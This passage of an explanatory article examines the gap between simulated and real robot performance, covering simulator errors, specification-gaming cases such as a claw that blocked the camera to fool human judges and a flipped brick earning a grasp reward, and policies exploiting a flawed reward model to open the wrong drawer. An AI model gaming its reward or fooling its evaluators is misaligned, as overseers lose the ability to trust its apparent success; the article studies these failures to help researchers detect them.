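The videos and simple bench tests revealed what was wrong. For example, a friction pin in the simulator could resist a turning force of 24.5 newton-millimetres, but the real pin held only about 4.5. With a 10-centimetre beam, the simulated pin could support 25 grams at the far end, while the real pin could support less than 5.

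| What the first simulator got wrong | What happened on the real course or the bench |
|---|---|
| Friction pins were over five times too strong | Pinned joints turned under small loads |
| Bricks never came apart | The battery box fell off on a steep ramp |
| Gears always stayed engaged | The motor whined and the wheels never turned |
| Tyres gripped the boards too well | A test car slid at a tilt of 15 or 23 degrees, depending on which way it faced |
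| Battery voltage stayed constant | Motors slowed under load |

One of the coding agents, running Anthropic's Opus 5.5, then repaired the simulator. It requested the bench tests, in which people tilted course boards until bricks slid and hung weights from joints until they gave way. It also compared each filmed run with its simulated twin at matching moments, adjusted the parameters and added effects that the simulator lacked, such as joints that peel apart. It kept a change only if the simulator then reproduced the runs used for fitting and also held up on a separate set of validation runs. The repaired simulator correctly predicted 35 of 38 filmed runs, including 9 of the 10 in the validation set. (The validation runs had influenced which changes survived, so they were not a fully independent test.)

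As an independent test of the repaired simulator, four agents running on Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol used it to design new robots. The team built all 86 designs that passed and gave each up to three attempts at the real course. Fifty-seven (66%) crossed it at least once. The share was 77% at the easiest level, 68% at the second and 42% at the hardest, where a design has less margin for error. The rise from 0% to 66% does not measure the effect of the repair alone, because these were new designs from a larger group of agents.

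At the two easier levels, 49 of 67 designs (73%) crossed. The team returned each of the 18 failures to the agent that had designed the robot. The agent watched the videos, noted where the real run differed from the simulated one, and judged whether the design, the simulator or the assembly was at fault. It could make a small change to its own copy of the simulator, but only if the change made the old design fail in simulation as it had in the video. It then produced a new design, which had to pass at least three of five simulations with randomly varied motor power and other uncertain values. After the team rebuilt and retested the robots, only five failures remained, raising the success rate to 93%.

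In one case, Opus 5.5 designed a robot with spoked wheels to climb over a row of round bumps. The simulated wheels crossed, but the real ones spun against a ridge. Opus 5.5 then lowered the simulator's friction between hard plastic and the bumps from 0.39 to 0.30, which made the simulated robot fail in the same way. Its next design, which had slower, stronger wheel-legs driven by worm gears, crossed the bumps.

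The 93% figure measures recovery on a course where the agent had already watched its robot fail. A new design on a new course would probably do worse. Nehme and colleagues attribute the gain mainly to redesign after watching the failure, but did not test how much the simulator corrections contributed. Some failures also had nothing to do with simulated physics. Robots built by hand can be slightly lopsided or have gears fitted too tightly.

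### Exploitation and ordinary error

Nehme and colleagues write that a simulator that nobody checks against reality "rewards agents for exploiting it". The failure of all 15 designs is consistent with that warning, but it doesn't prove that the agents exploited anything. If a simulator makes every pin five times too strong, a design that doesn't exploit the error and puts a normal load on a pin will also collapse, as would one by a human engineer who trusted the same strength figures.

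It helps to separate the two effects. Let S(π) be the score of a policy or design π in the simulator and R(π) its score in reality, so that the reality gap is S(π) − R(π). Suppose π* is the result of optimising in the simulator, and π₀ is a policy for the same task that nobody optimised there. Then

S(π*) − R(π*) = [S(π₀) − R(π₀)] + E

The term in brackets is ordinary modelling error, which affects even a policy that was not optimised in the simulator. E is what optimisation adds. If E is large and positive, optimisation has found behaviours that score too highly in the simulator. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* describes the gap as many smaller gaps with different physical causes. Two policies may run into different ones, so the choice of π₀ matters in practice.

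A robot-arm experiment gives an idea of how large the ordinary part can be. Hickok (2026), in *SO-101 Bench*, built a detailed simulation of a cheap robot arm, its table and dozens of household objects, then ran five control systems on 45 matching layouts in simulation and on the real arm. The tasks included putting objects in a plastic bin and placing one object between two others. Four of the systems were neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. The fifth was a language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, which wrote code to control the arm and used Galaxea 0.5, one of those networks, for grasping.

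| System | Successes in simulation (of 45) | Successes on the real arm (of 45) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol with Galaxea 0.5 | 38 | 29 |
| Galaxea 0.5 | 30 | 24 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 25 | 11 |
| π0.5 | 22 | 8 |
| MolmoAct2-SO101 | 11 | 7 |

The five systems ranked in the same order in simulation as in reality, but their success rates were between 9 and 31 percentage points higher in simulation. In 57 of the 225 pairs of runs, the system succeeded only in simulation, and in 10 it succeeded only in reality.

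The networks had hardly been optimised against the simulator's scoring, although a gap this lopsided looks like exploitation. People had operated the simulated arm by remote control to record 3,629 demonstrations, and the networks learned to copy them. Training rewarded them for moving as the person did, so a behaviour that happened to trick the simulator would have earned nothing extra. The simulator's scores affected the networks only when Hickok chose which saved version of each to use, based on 39 simulated episodes. The language model received no training on the task. The human operators may still have picked up habits that suited the simulated gripper, and the networks would have copied those too.

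Hickok attributes the drop in performance to ordinary mismatches in weight and size. The real bin was much lighter than the simulated one, so the arm easily knocked it, and a run failed if the bin moved more than half an inch. This accounts for much of the drop on the bin tasks, where GR00T N1.7 put a single object in the bin in 9 of 9 simulated runs but only 3 of 9 real ones. Many of the larger objects were also 10 to 30% smaller in simulation, which made them easier to grip and to fit into gaps.

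Ordinary errors can favour the simulator so strongly because a run succeeds only if every step does. To put an object in a bin, the arm must find it, grip it, carry it and release it without disturbing anything else. A difference between simulation and reality can spoil any of these steps, but it will seldom fix a run that was going to fail. In Hickok's experiment, 45% of the runs that succeeded in simulation failed in reality, while only 10% of those that failed in simulation succeeded in reality. A policy trained on simulated examples is also adapted to simulated weights and sizes, so it is likely to do worse when real objects are heavier or lighter, larger or smaller.

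How researchers choose what to test can widen the gap further. In *RoboBuilder*, the team built only designs that had passed in simulation, so almost every disagreement had to be a simulated success that failed in reality. The exception was a separate task in which each of the four agents designed one robot for all ten easy obstacles. The team ran these four robots on every real course, including those they had failed in simulation. The simulator predicted 19 successful crossings out of 40, and the real robots also made 19. Two robots did better in reality than in simulation, and two did worse. This comparison favours reality somewhat, because a simulated pass required three successful starts, while a real pass required only one success in up to three attempts. Still, most of the simulator's overestimate of success in the main results could come from building only the designs that passed,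 even if no agent looked for a flaw.

### Tests for exploitation

One way to identify exploitation is to remove the suspected flaw and compare how far each policy's score falls. Policies that rely on the flaw should lose more than those that had no chance to learn it. The scores that Kadian and colleagues report allow a rough version of this test. When they switched sliding off in the replica of their room, average SPL fell by 0.20 for the three policies trained with sliding and by 0.13 for the other six. In the cluttered scans, the drops were 0.27 and 0.17.

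By this measure, roughly a third of the performance that the sliding policies lost came from having trained with sliding. Policies trained without sliding would lose the rest too, because they also sometimes bump into things. The estimate rests on nine policies and, as before, the training runs also differed in their motion errors. But it suggests why the same paper can contain both the phrase "fail disastrously" and moderate real-world scores. Sliding inflated the simulated results of all the policies, and those that had learned to use it depended on it only in part.

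Monaci, Weinzaepfel and Wolf (2025), in *What does really matter in image goal navigation?*, changed the sliding setting while keeping other settings the same, but only in simulation. They gave agents the task of finding where a photograph had been taken, and trained and tested each type of agent once with sliding and once without. A small network trained entirely by trial and error reached the goal in 83.6% of runs with sliding and 31.7% without. A larger network, which had first learned to judge the relative positions of two cameras, reached it in 90.5% of runs with sliding and 81.7% without.

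Sliding made a comparison between research methods misleading. An earlier system that used the small network had reported 92% success, close to the larger network's 94%, which suggested that the extra preparation was unnecessary. But that system's code had left sliding on, Habitat's default, while most other groups had switched it off. Monaci and colleagues also found that agents trained with sliding learned to compare images less well, so the flaw affected perception as well as movement.

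The 52-point drop measures more than exploitation. Monaci and colleagues point out that the task becomes harder without sliding, because an agent that hits a wall often gets stuck and has to turn to free itself. Since they retrained the agents for each setting, part of the drop reflects how much harder the task is to learn. To isolate reliance on the flaw, a researcher would also have to test the agents trained with sliding in a setting without it.

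Removing a flaw from the simulator works as a test only when someone already suspects that flaw. For the other test, which doesn't require a suspect, researchers can keep optimising the policy in the simulator and measure it on the real robot at intervals. If the gap between simulated and real scores comes from ordinary error, it should stay about the same or narrow as the policy becomes more competent. If optimisation is finding flaws, the simulated score should keep rising while the real score levels off or falls. A widening gap would not identify the flaw, and it could also mean that the policy is becoming too finely tuned to simulated conditions. In either case, further optimisation would be making the simulated score a less reliable guide to real performance.

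None of these experiments tracked real performance in this way. Kadian and colleagues tested only one version of each policy. Testing ten versions of each would have taken about 400 hours of robot time. Hickok's networks were not optimised for success.

*RoboBuilder* comes closest, because some of its designs went through far more simulations than others before they passed. Its task-by-task results show little sign of a widening gap. At the easiest level, designs that passed within 10 simulations crossed the real course in 16 of 20 cases, and designs that needed more crossed in 14 of 19. But this was weak optimisation, because the agents mostly stopped at the first pass and many of their changes fixed genuine faults. The obstacles that took more attempts were also harder.

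The same agents did optimize much harder for lightness and speed. After a design passed, Nehme and colleagues gave the agent 50 more simulations to make it as light as possible and another 50 to make it as fast as possible. Depending on the agent, the typical light version had 52 to 70% of the original mass, and the typical fast version crossed in 22 to 58% of the original time. Each part an agent removes brings the remaining joints closer to their simulated limit, so these designs should be the most sensitive to any strength the simulator overestimates. The team left them out of its real-world tests. The paper's public release includes the files, so another laboratory could build the original, light and fast versions and compare how many of each cross.

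## Which odd solutions found in simulation are physically possible?

The first 15 *RoboBuilder* robots did what their designers wanted in simulation, but they needed stronger joints than the real parts could provide. Other simulated behaviours would work on a real machine, but nobody wants them. Stories about simulator exploits often confuse whether a behaviour is possible, which depends on physics and the machine, with whether the designer wanted it.

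| | Wanted | Unwanted |
|---|---|---|
| Possible on a real machine | An arm pushes a flat box against a wall so that it can grip the edge | An arm turns a brick over to collect a reward meant for lifting it |
| Impossible on a real machine | Small robots cross obstacles on joints five times stronger than the real ones | Aircraft brakes apply a force so large that the simulator records it as zero |

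Lehman and colleagues describe a 1997 experiment by Feldt in which an evolutionary algorithm searched for software that would stop a plane on an aircraft carrier with little stress on the plane, the cable or the pilot. It soon found software that braked so hard that the number for the force became too large for the computer to store and rolled over to zero, which the simulator scored as a perfect landing. On a real carrier, the same software would brake as hard as the equipment allowed.

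Behaviour that results from a simulator bug can still be physically possible. In another case, from 1996, a bug had disabled the main motor of a simulated robot arm, so the arm could not turn towards distant targets. It learned to swing its elbow slowly away from the target and then whip it back, which turned the whole robot a little each time. A real arm with a dead motor might also be able to move this way, if friction in the joint were strong enough to hold during the slow swing but not during the fast one.

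Other solutions break no physical law, but nobody would build them. One evolved design for an optical system scored twice as well as earlier designs but included a lens more than 20 metres thick.

### Walking without feet

The best-known borderline case comes from a study of damaged robots. In *Robots that can adapt like animals*, Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014) wanted a six-legged robot to recover from an injury within minutes. They first used a simulator to collect many different gaits that the robot could fall back on, sorted by the share of time that each foot spent on the ground. With five levels for each foot, from 0 to 100%, there were 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations. An evolutionary algorithm called MAP-Elites tried 40 million gaits, mostly random variations on those it had already found, and kept the fastest for each combination. After about two weeks, it had found gaits for roughly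 13,000 combinations.

The researchers thought one combination was impossible, the one in which all six feet touch the ground 0% of the time. According to Lehman and colleagues, MAP-Elites filled it with a robot that flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. (The scoring ignored the first few tenths of a second, before the robot had settled into its gait.)

This was a simulated robot, and Cully and colleagues report no run of the elbow gait on the physical one. They did carry out 320 experiments in which the physical robot searched the collection for a gait that suited its condition. It began with the gait that was fastest in simulation, walked for five seconds and measured its speed. It then used the error to correct its predictions for similar gaits. If S is a gait's speed in simulation and R its speed in reality, the prediction for gait x after one trial of gait y is roughly

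S(x) + w · [R(y) − S(y)]

where w is close to 1 if the two gaits use the feet in nearly the same way and close to 0 if they are very different. Suppose gait y walks at 0.40 m/s in simulation, but the damaged robot manages only 0.10. If gait x has a simulated speed of 0.35 m/s and w is 0.5, its prediction drops to 0.20, and the robot will probably try something less similar next. The search normally stopped once the robot had found a gait at least 90% as fast as the best prediction.

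| Condition of the physical robot | Standard hand-designed gait (m/s) | Gait found by the search, median (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| One leg shortened by half | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| One leg without power | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| One leg missing | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Two legs missing | 0.05 | 0.17 |

With a damaged robot, the search typically took eight trials and about a minute. So gaits that no person designed, found in a simulation of an intact robot, worked on damaged hardware after a few corrections.

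The same set-up was poorly suited to testing the elbow gait. The robot estimated its speed with a depth camera on top of its body, which would have been underneath after a flip. When damage made the robot flip over, the system wrongly recorded a movement of several metres forwards or backwards. The team therefore counted any distance below zero or above two metres as zero, so even an elbow gait that worked perfectly would probably have scored zero. Without this correction, a robot that fell over could have appeared to be the fastest, which would have been a measurement exploit on real hardware.

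Batra, Fontaine and colleagues later found a similar trick in a simulated humanoid. They combined reinforcement learning with a search like MAP-Elites in *Proximal Policy Gradient Arborescence for Quality Diversity Reinforcement Learning* (2023). They looked for the fastest way to move for each combination of the time the left and right feet spent on the ground. One result was a jumping gait, with the left foot on the ground 30% of the time and the right foot 22%.

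Tasks of this kind usually end the attempt when the robot's torso drops below a certain height, which saves computing time and keeps useless thrashing out of the training data. Batra and colleagues removed this rule to see what would happen, as they told Dharna and colleagues. The humanoid immediately fell over and learned to push itself along with its hips, holding its torso and hands in the air. Each foot touched the ground almost 0% of the time, which the researchers had assumed was impossible.

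A real humanoid could probably scoot across a floor on its hips, since people can. Dharna and colleagues describe this case, together with hide-and-seek, as agents exploiting bugs in a physics engine, but their account of the humanoid mentions no bug. The researchers had removed the only rule that required the robot to stay upright. The speed a real humanoid could reach is much less certain, because the gait depends on sliding, and Le Lidec and colleagues found that contact models differ mainly in how they treat sliding. A real robot would also scrape its casing. The elbow gait seems more likely to work on a physical robot, since it replaces one set of contact points with another.

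It is also unclear whether either gait was unwanted. Lehman and colleagues list elbow walking among "unexpected, yet valid" solutions, while Dharna and colleagues call both gaits exploits. In both searches, the researchers had asked for fast movement at every level of foot contact, including zero, so both gaits met the request. But the hip slide would not suit someone who wanted a humanoid to carry a tray. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that good and bad surprises lie on a spectrum, with no objective way to tell them apart.

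### The upside-down brick

The arm that flipped a Lego brick instead of stacking it is a clearer case of unwanted behaviour. In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) trained it in a simulation that closely matched their laboratory's real Jaco arm, which has six arm joints and three fingers.

An arm that moves at random will almost never stack two bricks, so it learned nothing when the team rewarded only stacking. The team added rewards for earlier steps, and in the published version the arm earned 0.125 for reaching the brick, 0.25 for grasping it and 1 for stacking it. The program counted the brick as grasped if it was at least three centimetres above the table, "which is only possible if the arm is holding the brick".

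That assumption depends on which point of the brick the program measures. At one stage of designing the reward, the team used the wrong point, and the arm learned to flip the brick instead of lifting it. Krakovna and colleagues first described the reward as depending on the height of the bottom face. When a reader asked why the arm had not put the upside-down brick on top of the other one, they explained that the reward was a fixed amount, given once the bottom face was above three centimetres, so raising it further would not have increased the reward.

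Flipping the brick was easier than stacking it but probably earned less reward. Each attempt lasted 150 steps, and the arm received a reward at every step. A brick that counted as grasped throughout would earn 0.25 per step, or 37.5 in total, while policies that stacked reliably earned more than 100. The learning algorithm converged on flipping because it found that reward first.

The flip does not depend on false physics. The arm's motors supply the energy, the fingers push on the brick, and the brick tips over as a real one would. Another failure in the paper is also physically possible: the arm did not stack the brick because it would have lost the grasping reward before the stacking reward began. Popov and colleagues mention early experiments on the physical arm, where performance and learning speed generally matched the simulation, but they do not report a flip there. A real flip is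 therefore plausible but not demonstrated, since a real arm that can stack bricks could probably also knock one over.

### Grasping with the help of a wall

*Learning to Grasp the Ungraspable with Emergent Extrinsic Dexterity* (Zhou and Held, 2022) describes an unusual strategy that carried over to a physical robot. The robot had to pick up a large, flat box with a simple two-fingered gripper. The box was too wide to grip from above, and the table was in the way of putting a finger underneath to grip it from the side.

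The reward depended on how close the gripper was to the desired grasp and how far that grasp was below the surface of the table. The box lay in a bin, and the reward had no term for the bin's walls. In simulation, the policy learned to press the top finger against the side of the box and push it against the wall until it tilted. It then slid the lower finger underneath and let the box drop onto it. Sometimes it stood the box on its side instead. When Zhou and Held removed the walls and trained again, the success rate was 0%, and the policies pushed the box off the table.

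They then ran the policies on a physical Franka Panda arm without further training. They made ten attempts at each of ten test cases, which varied in size, weight, friction and shape. An attempt succeeded if the robot closed its gripper and lifted the object.

| Training in simulation | Success on the physical arm |
|---|---|
| One fixed simulated environment | 33% |
| Many environments with varied box sizes, densities, friction and controller settings | 78% |

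Both policies used similar strategies, so the difference in their results came from how reliably they carried them out. The policy from the fixed environment had trained without variation, and most of the real objects fell outside even the range used to train the other policy. The better policy had trained only on boxes, yet it succeeded in 24 of 30 attempts with a bottle and a food container, which the team tested in two starting positions. A trick can therefore be physically possible and still fail two times out of three because the policy is too closely tuned to one simulated box.

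Zhou and Held also reduced the simulator's errors before training. MuJoCo's default settings sometimes produced unrealistic contacts, so they halved the time step to one millisecond and turned on extra calculations to prevent slipping. They did not report how a policy trained with the default settings would have done on the real arm. The strategy was also partly expected, because they had put the box in a bin so that the robot could use the walls, though they left the robot to work out how.

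### What a hardware test can show

Testing a policy on a real robot shows whether its behaviour works, but not whether anyone wanted it. The wall and brick strategies are both physically possible, so the test gives no reason to reject either. An exploit of the stated goal can therefore work on a real robot as well as a useful discovery can.

More accurate simulation doesn't remove such exploits either. Lehman and colleagues describe how Krcah tried to evolve simulated creatures that could jump. He first rewarded creatures for the maximum height of their centre of gravity, and some evolved into tall towers that did not move. He then rewarded the height reached by the block that started closest to the ground, and creatures evolved with a heavy head on a long pole. They kicked off and fell head first, which swung the foot of the pole into the air. Like the falling towers that Sims evolved, both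 designs would have scored well in a perfect physics engine.

The direct hardware evidence for this conclusion is one-sided, because both Cully and colleagues and Zhou and Held ran only useful behaviours on physical robots. The elbow gait, the hip slide and the flipped brick all come from simulation. But a designer's dislike of a movement does not affect whether it is physically possible, so the success of the wall strategy is also evidence that an unwanted strategy of similar difficulty could transfer.

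An unwanted strategy could carry over to the real laboratory even if the faulty reward were not used there. A policy that learned to flip bricks in simulation and was then frozen would flip real ones too. The reward would matter again only if someone used it to evaluate the robot or to continue its training.

To catch the problem, researchers need a test of success that matches their goal more closely than the reward does. Zhou and Held trained their policy to reach a position, but judged the physical robot by whether it lifted the object. The same test would have shown that the brick-flipping arm failed, because its brick never left the table.

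## Can a flaw in the judge, exploited in simulation, survive on a real robot?

Whether a robot lifted an object is a good test only if the judge can tell. When the judge is a person watching a video, or a neural network trained to score videos, a policy can learn behaviour that only looks successful. The best-known example occurred only in simulation, but a 2026 experiment ran a similar behaviour on a physical arm.

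### The claw that blocked the camera

OpenAI's blog post *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a robot that was supposed to grasp objects. It learned to place its gripper between the camera and the object so that it "only appeared to be grasping it", and the human judges who watched the videos approved.

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, explain the training method. A person watches two clips, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one. A neural network called a reward model learns to predict these choices, and reinforcement learning then trains the policy to maximise the predicted reward. If the model gives the two clips total rewards of R₁ and R₂, it predicts that the person will prefer the first with probability

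P = exp(R₁) / [exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)]

If two clips have equal rewards, the predicted chance that a person prefers either one is 50%, and if one clip's reward is higher by 1, the predicted chance that the person prefers it is 73%. Training adjusts the rewards until these predictions fit the person's choices. If people keep preferring clips in which the claw covers the object, those clips get a high reward, and the policy produces more of them.

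The robot was simulated. The OpenAI post says that the team tested its method on simulated robots and Atari games, and *AI Deception* (2023), a survey, describes a simulated hand that never touched the ball. Retellings often leave the impression that the robot was real. Dharna and colleagues, for example, don't mention a simulator when they tell the story, and their abstract speaks of "physical manipulation tasks". All the robot tasks in the paper by Christiano and colleagues ran in MuJoCo, and the instructions told the judges that they would see a "virtual robot". That paper doesn't mention the claw, so the first-hand evidence is a few sentences and an animation, with no figures on how often the trick worked.

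The trick works because a camera records the direction of each point but not its distance. In the simplest model of a camera, a point that lies X to the side and Z in front of the lens appears in the image at

x = f · X / Z

where f depends on the lens. A point 5 cm to the side at a distance of 50 cm lands on the same spot as a point 6 cm to the side at 60 cm. A claw can therefore line up perfectly with a ball that is 10 cm behind it. Its apparent size is little help, since a 10 cm claw at 50 cm looks as wide as a 12 cm claw at 60 cm. People usually also judge depth from shadows, textures and the slightly different views of their two eyes, but a flat video of a sparse simulated scene offers few of these cues.

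OpenAI solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to estimate. The post doesn't explain how they helped, but lines at fixed positions probably gave the judges reference points for distance. The physics and the learning algorithm didn't need to change, because the fault was in what the judges could see. More feedback without the lines would probably not have helped. Christiano and colleagues found that collecting comparisons throughout training keeps a policy from exploiting weaknesses in the reward model, but this can only correct errors that the person notices.

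A second camera also works, because a side view reveals a gap that is invisible from the front. OpenAI's *Learning dexterity*, about a robot hand that turns objects, describes using three cameras to resolve such ambiguities. *ARC* (2026) similarly instructs a model that directs a robot from camera images to judge distance from the outside view, because near and far objects look almost the same from the wrist camera.

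The claw example is evidence that a policy can exploit a judge's blind spot. It only suggests that the behaviour would transfer to a physical robot, because OpenAI reports no test with a real gripper.

### Neural networks as judges

People are too slow to score the thousands of attempts that reinforcement learning needs, so researchers have trained general-purpose reward models to do it. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) started from a vision-language model, a network that takes in images and text. They trained it to score videos of whole attempts from 1 (no relevant change) to 5 (task complete). Most robot recordings show successes, so the team created examples of failure by cutting successful videos short or pairing them with instructions that the robot had not carried out.

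The team then used the larger version, RoboReward-8B, to train policies on a real arm. Success at opening a drawer rose from 10% to 80%, and success at putting a toy monkey on a towel rose from 5% to 50%. With a person giving the rewards, the figures were 90% and 75%. (Each figure comes from 20 trials.)

*Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) describes another such model, trained on more than a million recordings from people and 21 kinds of robot. Robometer receives an instruction and eight frames of video. For each frame, it estimates how far the task has progressed and the probability that the robot has succeeded. It also learned from comparisons between better and worse attempts. Some comparisons included a video of a different task from the one in the instruction, and the model was trained to give that video a progress score of zero.

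When Liang and colleagues trained a real arm, its success rate rose from 20% to 85% with Robometer but only to 55% with a smaller version of RoboReward. They attribute the difference to RoboReward's tendency to give top scores for unrelated tasks, such as picking up the wrong object. In *CRITICHACK*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) then found a similar flaw in Robometer and measured what happens to a policy trained against Robometer.

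### The wrong drawer

In their main task, a simulated arm had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. An attempt succeeded if the middle drawer ended at least 54 millimetres open. A failed attempt counted as a wrong-object failure if the arm pulled the upper drawer more than 20 millimetres further out. The team determined these outcomes from the simulator's record of the drawers' positions, which Robometer never received.

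The starting policy had learned from demonstrations, without a reward model. In 512 test attempts, it succeeded 17.2% of the time and opened the wrong drawer 14.1% of the time. Each Robometer training run then gave it 5,040 practice attempts, with Robometer's final estimate of success as the only reward. Comparison runs used either the true opening of the middle drawer or RoboReward-8B for the reward.

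| Reward used in training | Change in success (percentage points) | Change in wrong-drawer failures (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer, 5 runs | +10.2 ± 3.4 | +10.9 ± 3.6 |
| RoboReward-8B, 3 runs | +5.9 ± 4.7 | +11.6 ± 3.8 |
| True drawer opening, 5 runs | +13.9 ± 4.4 | +1.6 ± 3.6 |

Every Robometer run increased both outcomes. Three more runs with each reward gave a similar result. Across all eight runs of each kind, training on Robometer produced 8.3 ± 3.3 points more wrong-drawer failures (95% interval) than training on the true opening. The runs shared the same task, starting policy and learning algorithm, so the difference must come from the reward.

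### The same policies on a physical arm

Luo and colleagues then ran the policies on a real Franka Research 3 arm without further training. They tested the starting policy, three policies from the Robometer runs and three from the runs on true opening. In each of 120 rounds, the starting policy, one Robometer policy and one true-opening policy made one attempt each, in random order. Each trained policy made 40 attempts in total. The thresholds, 6 centimetres for the middle drawer and 2 for the upper one, were almost the same as in simulation.

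| Policy on the real arm | Successes (of 120) | Wrong-drawer failures (of 120) |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 13 (10.8%) | 10 (8.3%) |
| Trained with Robometer | 21 (17.5%) | 29 (24.2%) |
| Trained on true drawer opening | 24 (20.0%) | 12 (10.0%) |

Policies trained with Robometer opened the wrong drawer more often than policies trained on true opening, by 14.2 percentage points (95% interval 4.2 to 25.0). The team had chosen this comparison before the first trial. The three Robometer policies failed this way 9, 11 and 9 times in 40 attempts each, against 3, 5 and 4 for the others. The evidence that Robometer training improved success is weaker. The success rate rose from 10.8% to 17.5%, but this could be chance, because the interval runs from a loss of 2.5 points to a gain of 15.9.

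The exploit survived on a real robot because pulling the upper drawer, unlike sliding along walls in Habitat, does not depend on unrealistic physics. The policies had already learned to pull that drawer in simulation, so they kept doing it even though Robometer was no longer rewarding them.

The judge's flaw also carried over to the real robot. When the team showed Robometer the videos of the starting policy's 120 real attempts, it gave the wrong-drawer failures an average score of 0.59, the successes 0.34 and the other failures 0.01. With only 10 wrong-drawer failures and 13 successes, the gap between those two groups could be due to chance, but both scored far above the overall average of 0.10. Training on the real arm with Robometer as the judge would therefore probably reward the same mistake.

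The trials covered one task on one arm, and the team built the real scene at full scale to match the simulation's cabinet position, drawers, initial openings and cameras. The trials therefore don't show how often the policies would open the wrong drawer of a different cabinet. In an earlier test, with a different starting policy and 40 attempts per policy, failure rates moved in the same direction, but the test was too small to be conclusive. Wrong-drawer failures rose from 22.5% to 37.5% after Robometer training and fell to 17.5% after training on true opening.

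### Why training increased both outcomes

It may seem odd that one reward made the policy both better and worse. An idealised version of the training explains it. Suppose the algorithm looks for the policy π that maximises

E[r] − β · KL(π, π₀)

The first term is the average reward. The KL divergence in the second measures how far the policy's behaviour has moved from that of the starting policy π₀, and β sets how heavily the objective penalises that change. A large β keeps the policy close to π₀, so optimisation is weak.

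Now group the attempts by outcome. Let q(c) be the share of outcome c before training and p(c) its share afterwards, and suppose for simplicity that every attempt with outcome c earns the same reward r(c). The algorithm then maximises

Σ p(c) · r(c) − β · Σ p(c) · ln[p(c) / q(c)]

At the best solution, moving a little probability from one outcome to another cannot help, so r(c) − β · ln[p(c) / q(c)] must be the same for every outcome. Solving for p(c) gives

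p(c) = q(c) · exp[r(c) / β] / Z

where Z is the number that makes the shares add up to 1. Each outcome's share grows or shrinks according to the exponential of its reward divided by β.

Here is an example with made-up rewards, starting shares close to those in the drawer task, and β = 0.5.

| Outcome | Share before | Reward | exp(r/β) | Share × exp(r/β) | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right drawer | 17% | 0.80 | 4.95 | 0.84 | 34% |
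| Wrong drawer | 14% | 0.75 | 4.48 | 0.63 | 25% |
| Other failure | 69% | 0.20 | 1.49 | 1.03 | 41% |

This judge scores opening the right drawer higher than opening the wrong one, yet wrong-drawer failures still rise by 11 points. Under weak optimisation, an outcome becomes more common whenever its reward is above the starting policy's average. That average is only 0.38 here, because most of the starting policy's attempts achieve almost nothing and score 0.20. Opening either drawer scores above the average, so both outcomes replace some of those attempts.

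Wrong-drawer failures remain common until optimisation is extreme. At β = 0.1, the shares are still 66% right drawer, 33% wrong drawer and 1% other failures. Wrong-drawer failures fall below 1% only at β = 0.01, because the judge gives the right drawer a slightly higher reward (0.80 against 0.75). If those two rewards were swapped, success would rise to 31% at β = 0.5 and 42% at β = 0.1, then fall to about 1% at β = 0.01.

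Luo and colleagues saw such a collapse in a simpler form of training, in which the policy could control its movements only by choosing among 24 fixed sequences of random noise. In one run, successes fell from 12 to 4 out of 64, and wrong-drawer failures rose from 8 to 54.

In practice, scores vary within each outcome, so the full formula averages exp(r/β) over all the attempts with that outcome. This gives rare high scores extra weight. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) applies the same formula to language models that agree too readily with their users. It shows that under strong optimisation, a few very high scores can outweigh a higher average.

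The team checked the formula by reweighting the starting policy's 512 attempts, choosing β to match the reward gain from training. The formula predicted rises of 9.7 points in success and 7.2 in wrong-drawer failures, compared with measured rises of 10.0 and 10.2 over all eight Robometer runs. It correctly predicted that both would rise but underestimated the increase in wrong-drawer failures, perhaps because reweighting can only change how often existing behaviours occur, while training also creates new ones.

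### Why Robometer looked accurate

Robometer passed two checks that a careful engineer might make before trusting a reward model: it scored successes above failures, and the policy succeeded more often after training.

The usual measure for the first check is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Robometer's AUROC was 0.850 on the starting policy's attempts. But it was 0.539, barely better than guessing, when Luo and colleagues compared successes with wrong-drawer failures alone. It was 0.914 against all the other failures.

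The overall figure is an average of the other two, weighted by how common each kind of failure is. Of the 424 failures, 72 (17%) involved the wrong drawer:

0.17 × 0.539 + 0.83 × 0.914 = 0.850

Even if Robometer had ranked every wrong-drawer failure above every success, its overall AUROC would still have been 0.76. Training made these failures more common, but they were too rare at the start to affect the average much.

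Lee and colleagues argued that a reward model's accuracy on recorded attempts is a good guide to how well it will train a policy. In their simulated tasks, the correlation between the two was 0.83. The drawer results are consistent with this, since Robometer was fairly accurate and success rose. But a success rate doesn't distinguish between kinds of failure, so a robot that opens the wrong drawer scores zero, the same as one that leaves the cabinet untouched.

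To find out what Robometer had missed, Luo and colleagues rescored 3,584 simulated attempts, changing the instruction but not the images.

| Instruction given to Robometer | Average score when the middle drawer opened | Average score when only the upper drawer opened |
|---|---|---|
| Open the middle drawer | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Open the top drawer | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Pick up the cup | 0.01 | 0.02 |

Robometer distinguished opening a drawer from picking up a cup. But when the instruction named the top drawer, it still gave higher scores to attempts that had opened the middle one. RoboReward-8B made the same mistake. This fits with Liang and colleagues' finding that Robometer distinguishes between tasks better than rival models do, because two tasks are easier to tell apart than two drawers. Robometer's training included videos that did not match their instructions, but the mismatched pairs came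 from across a huge collection, so most probably showed obviously different tasks. Luo and colleagues recommend adding examples of the right action on the wrong object in the same scene.

### Predicting the effect before training

The formula uses only the starting policy's attempts and their scores, so it can also predict where a problem will appear. Luo and colleagues tested this in a second simulated task, where the arm had to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block with another cube of nearly the same red nearby.

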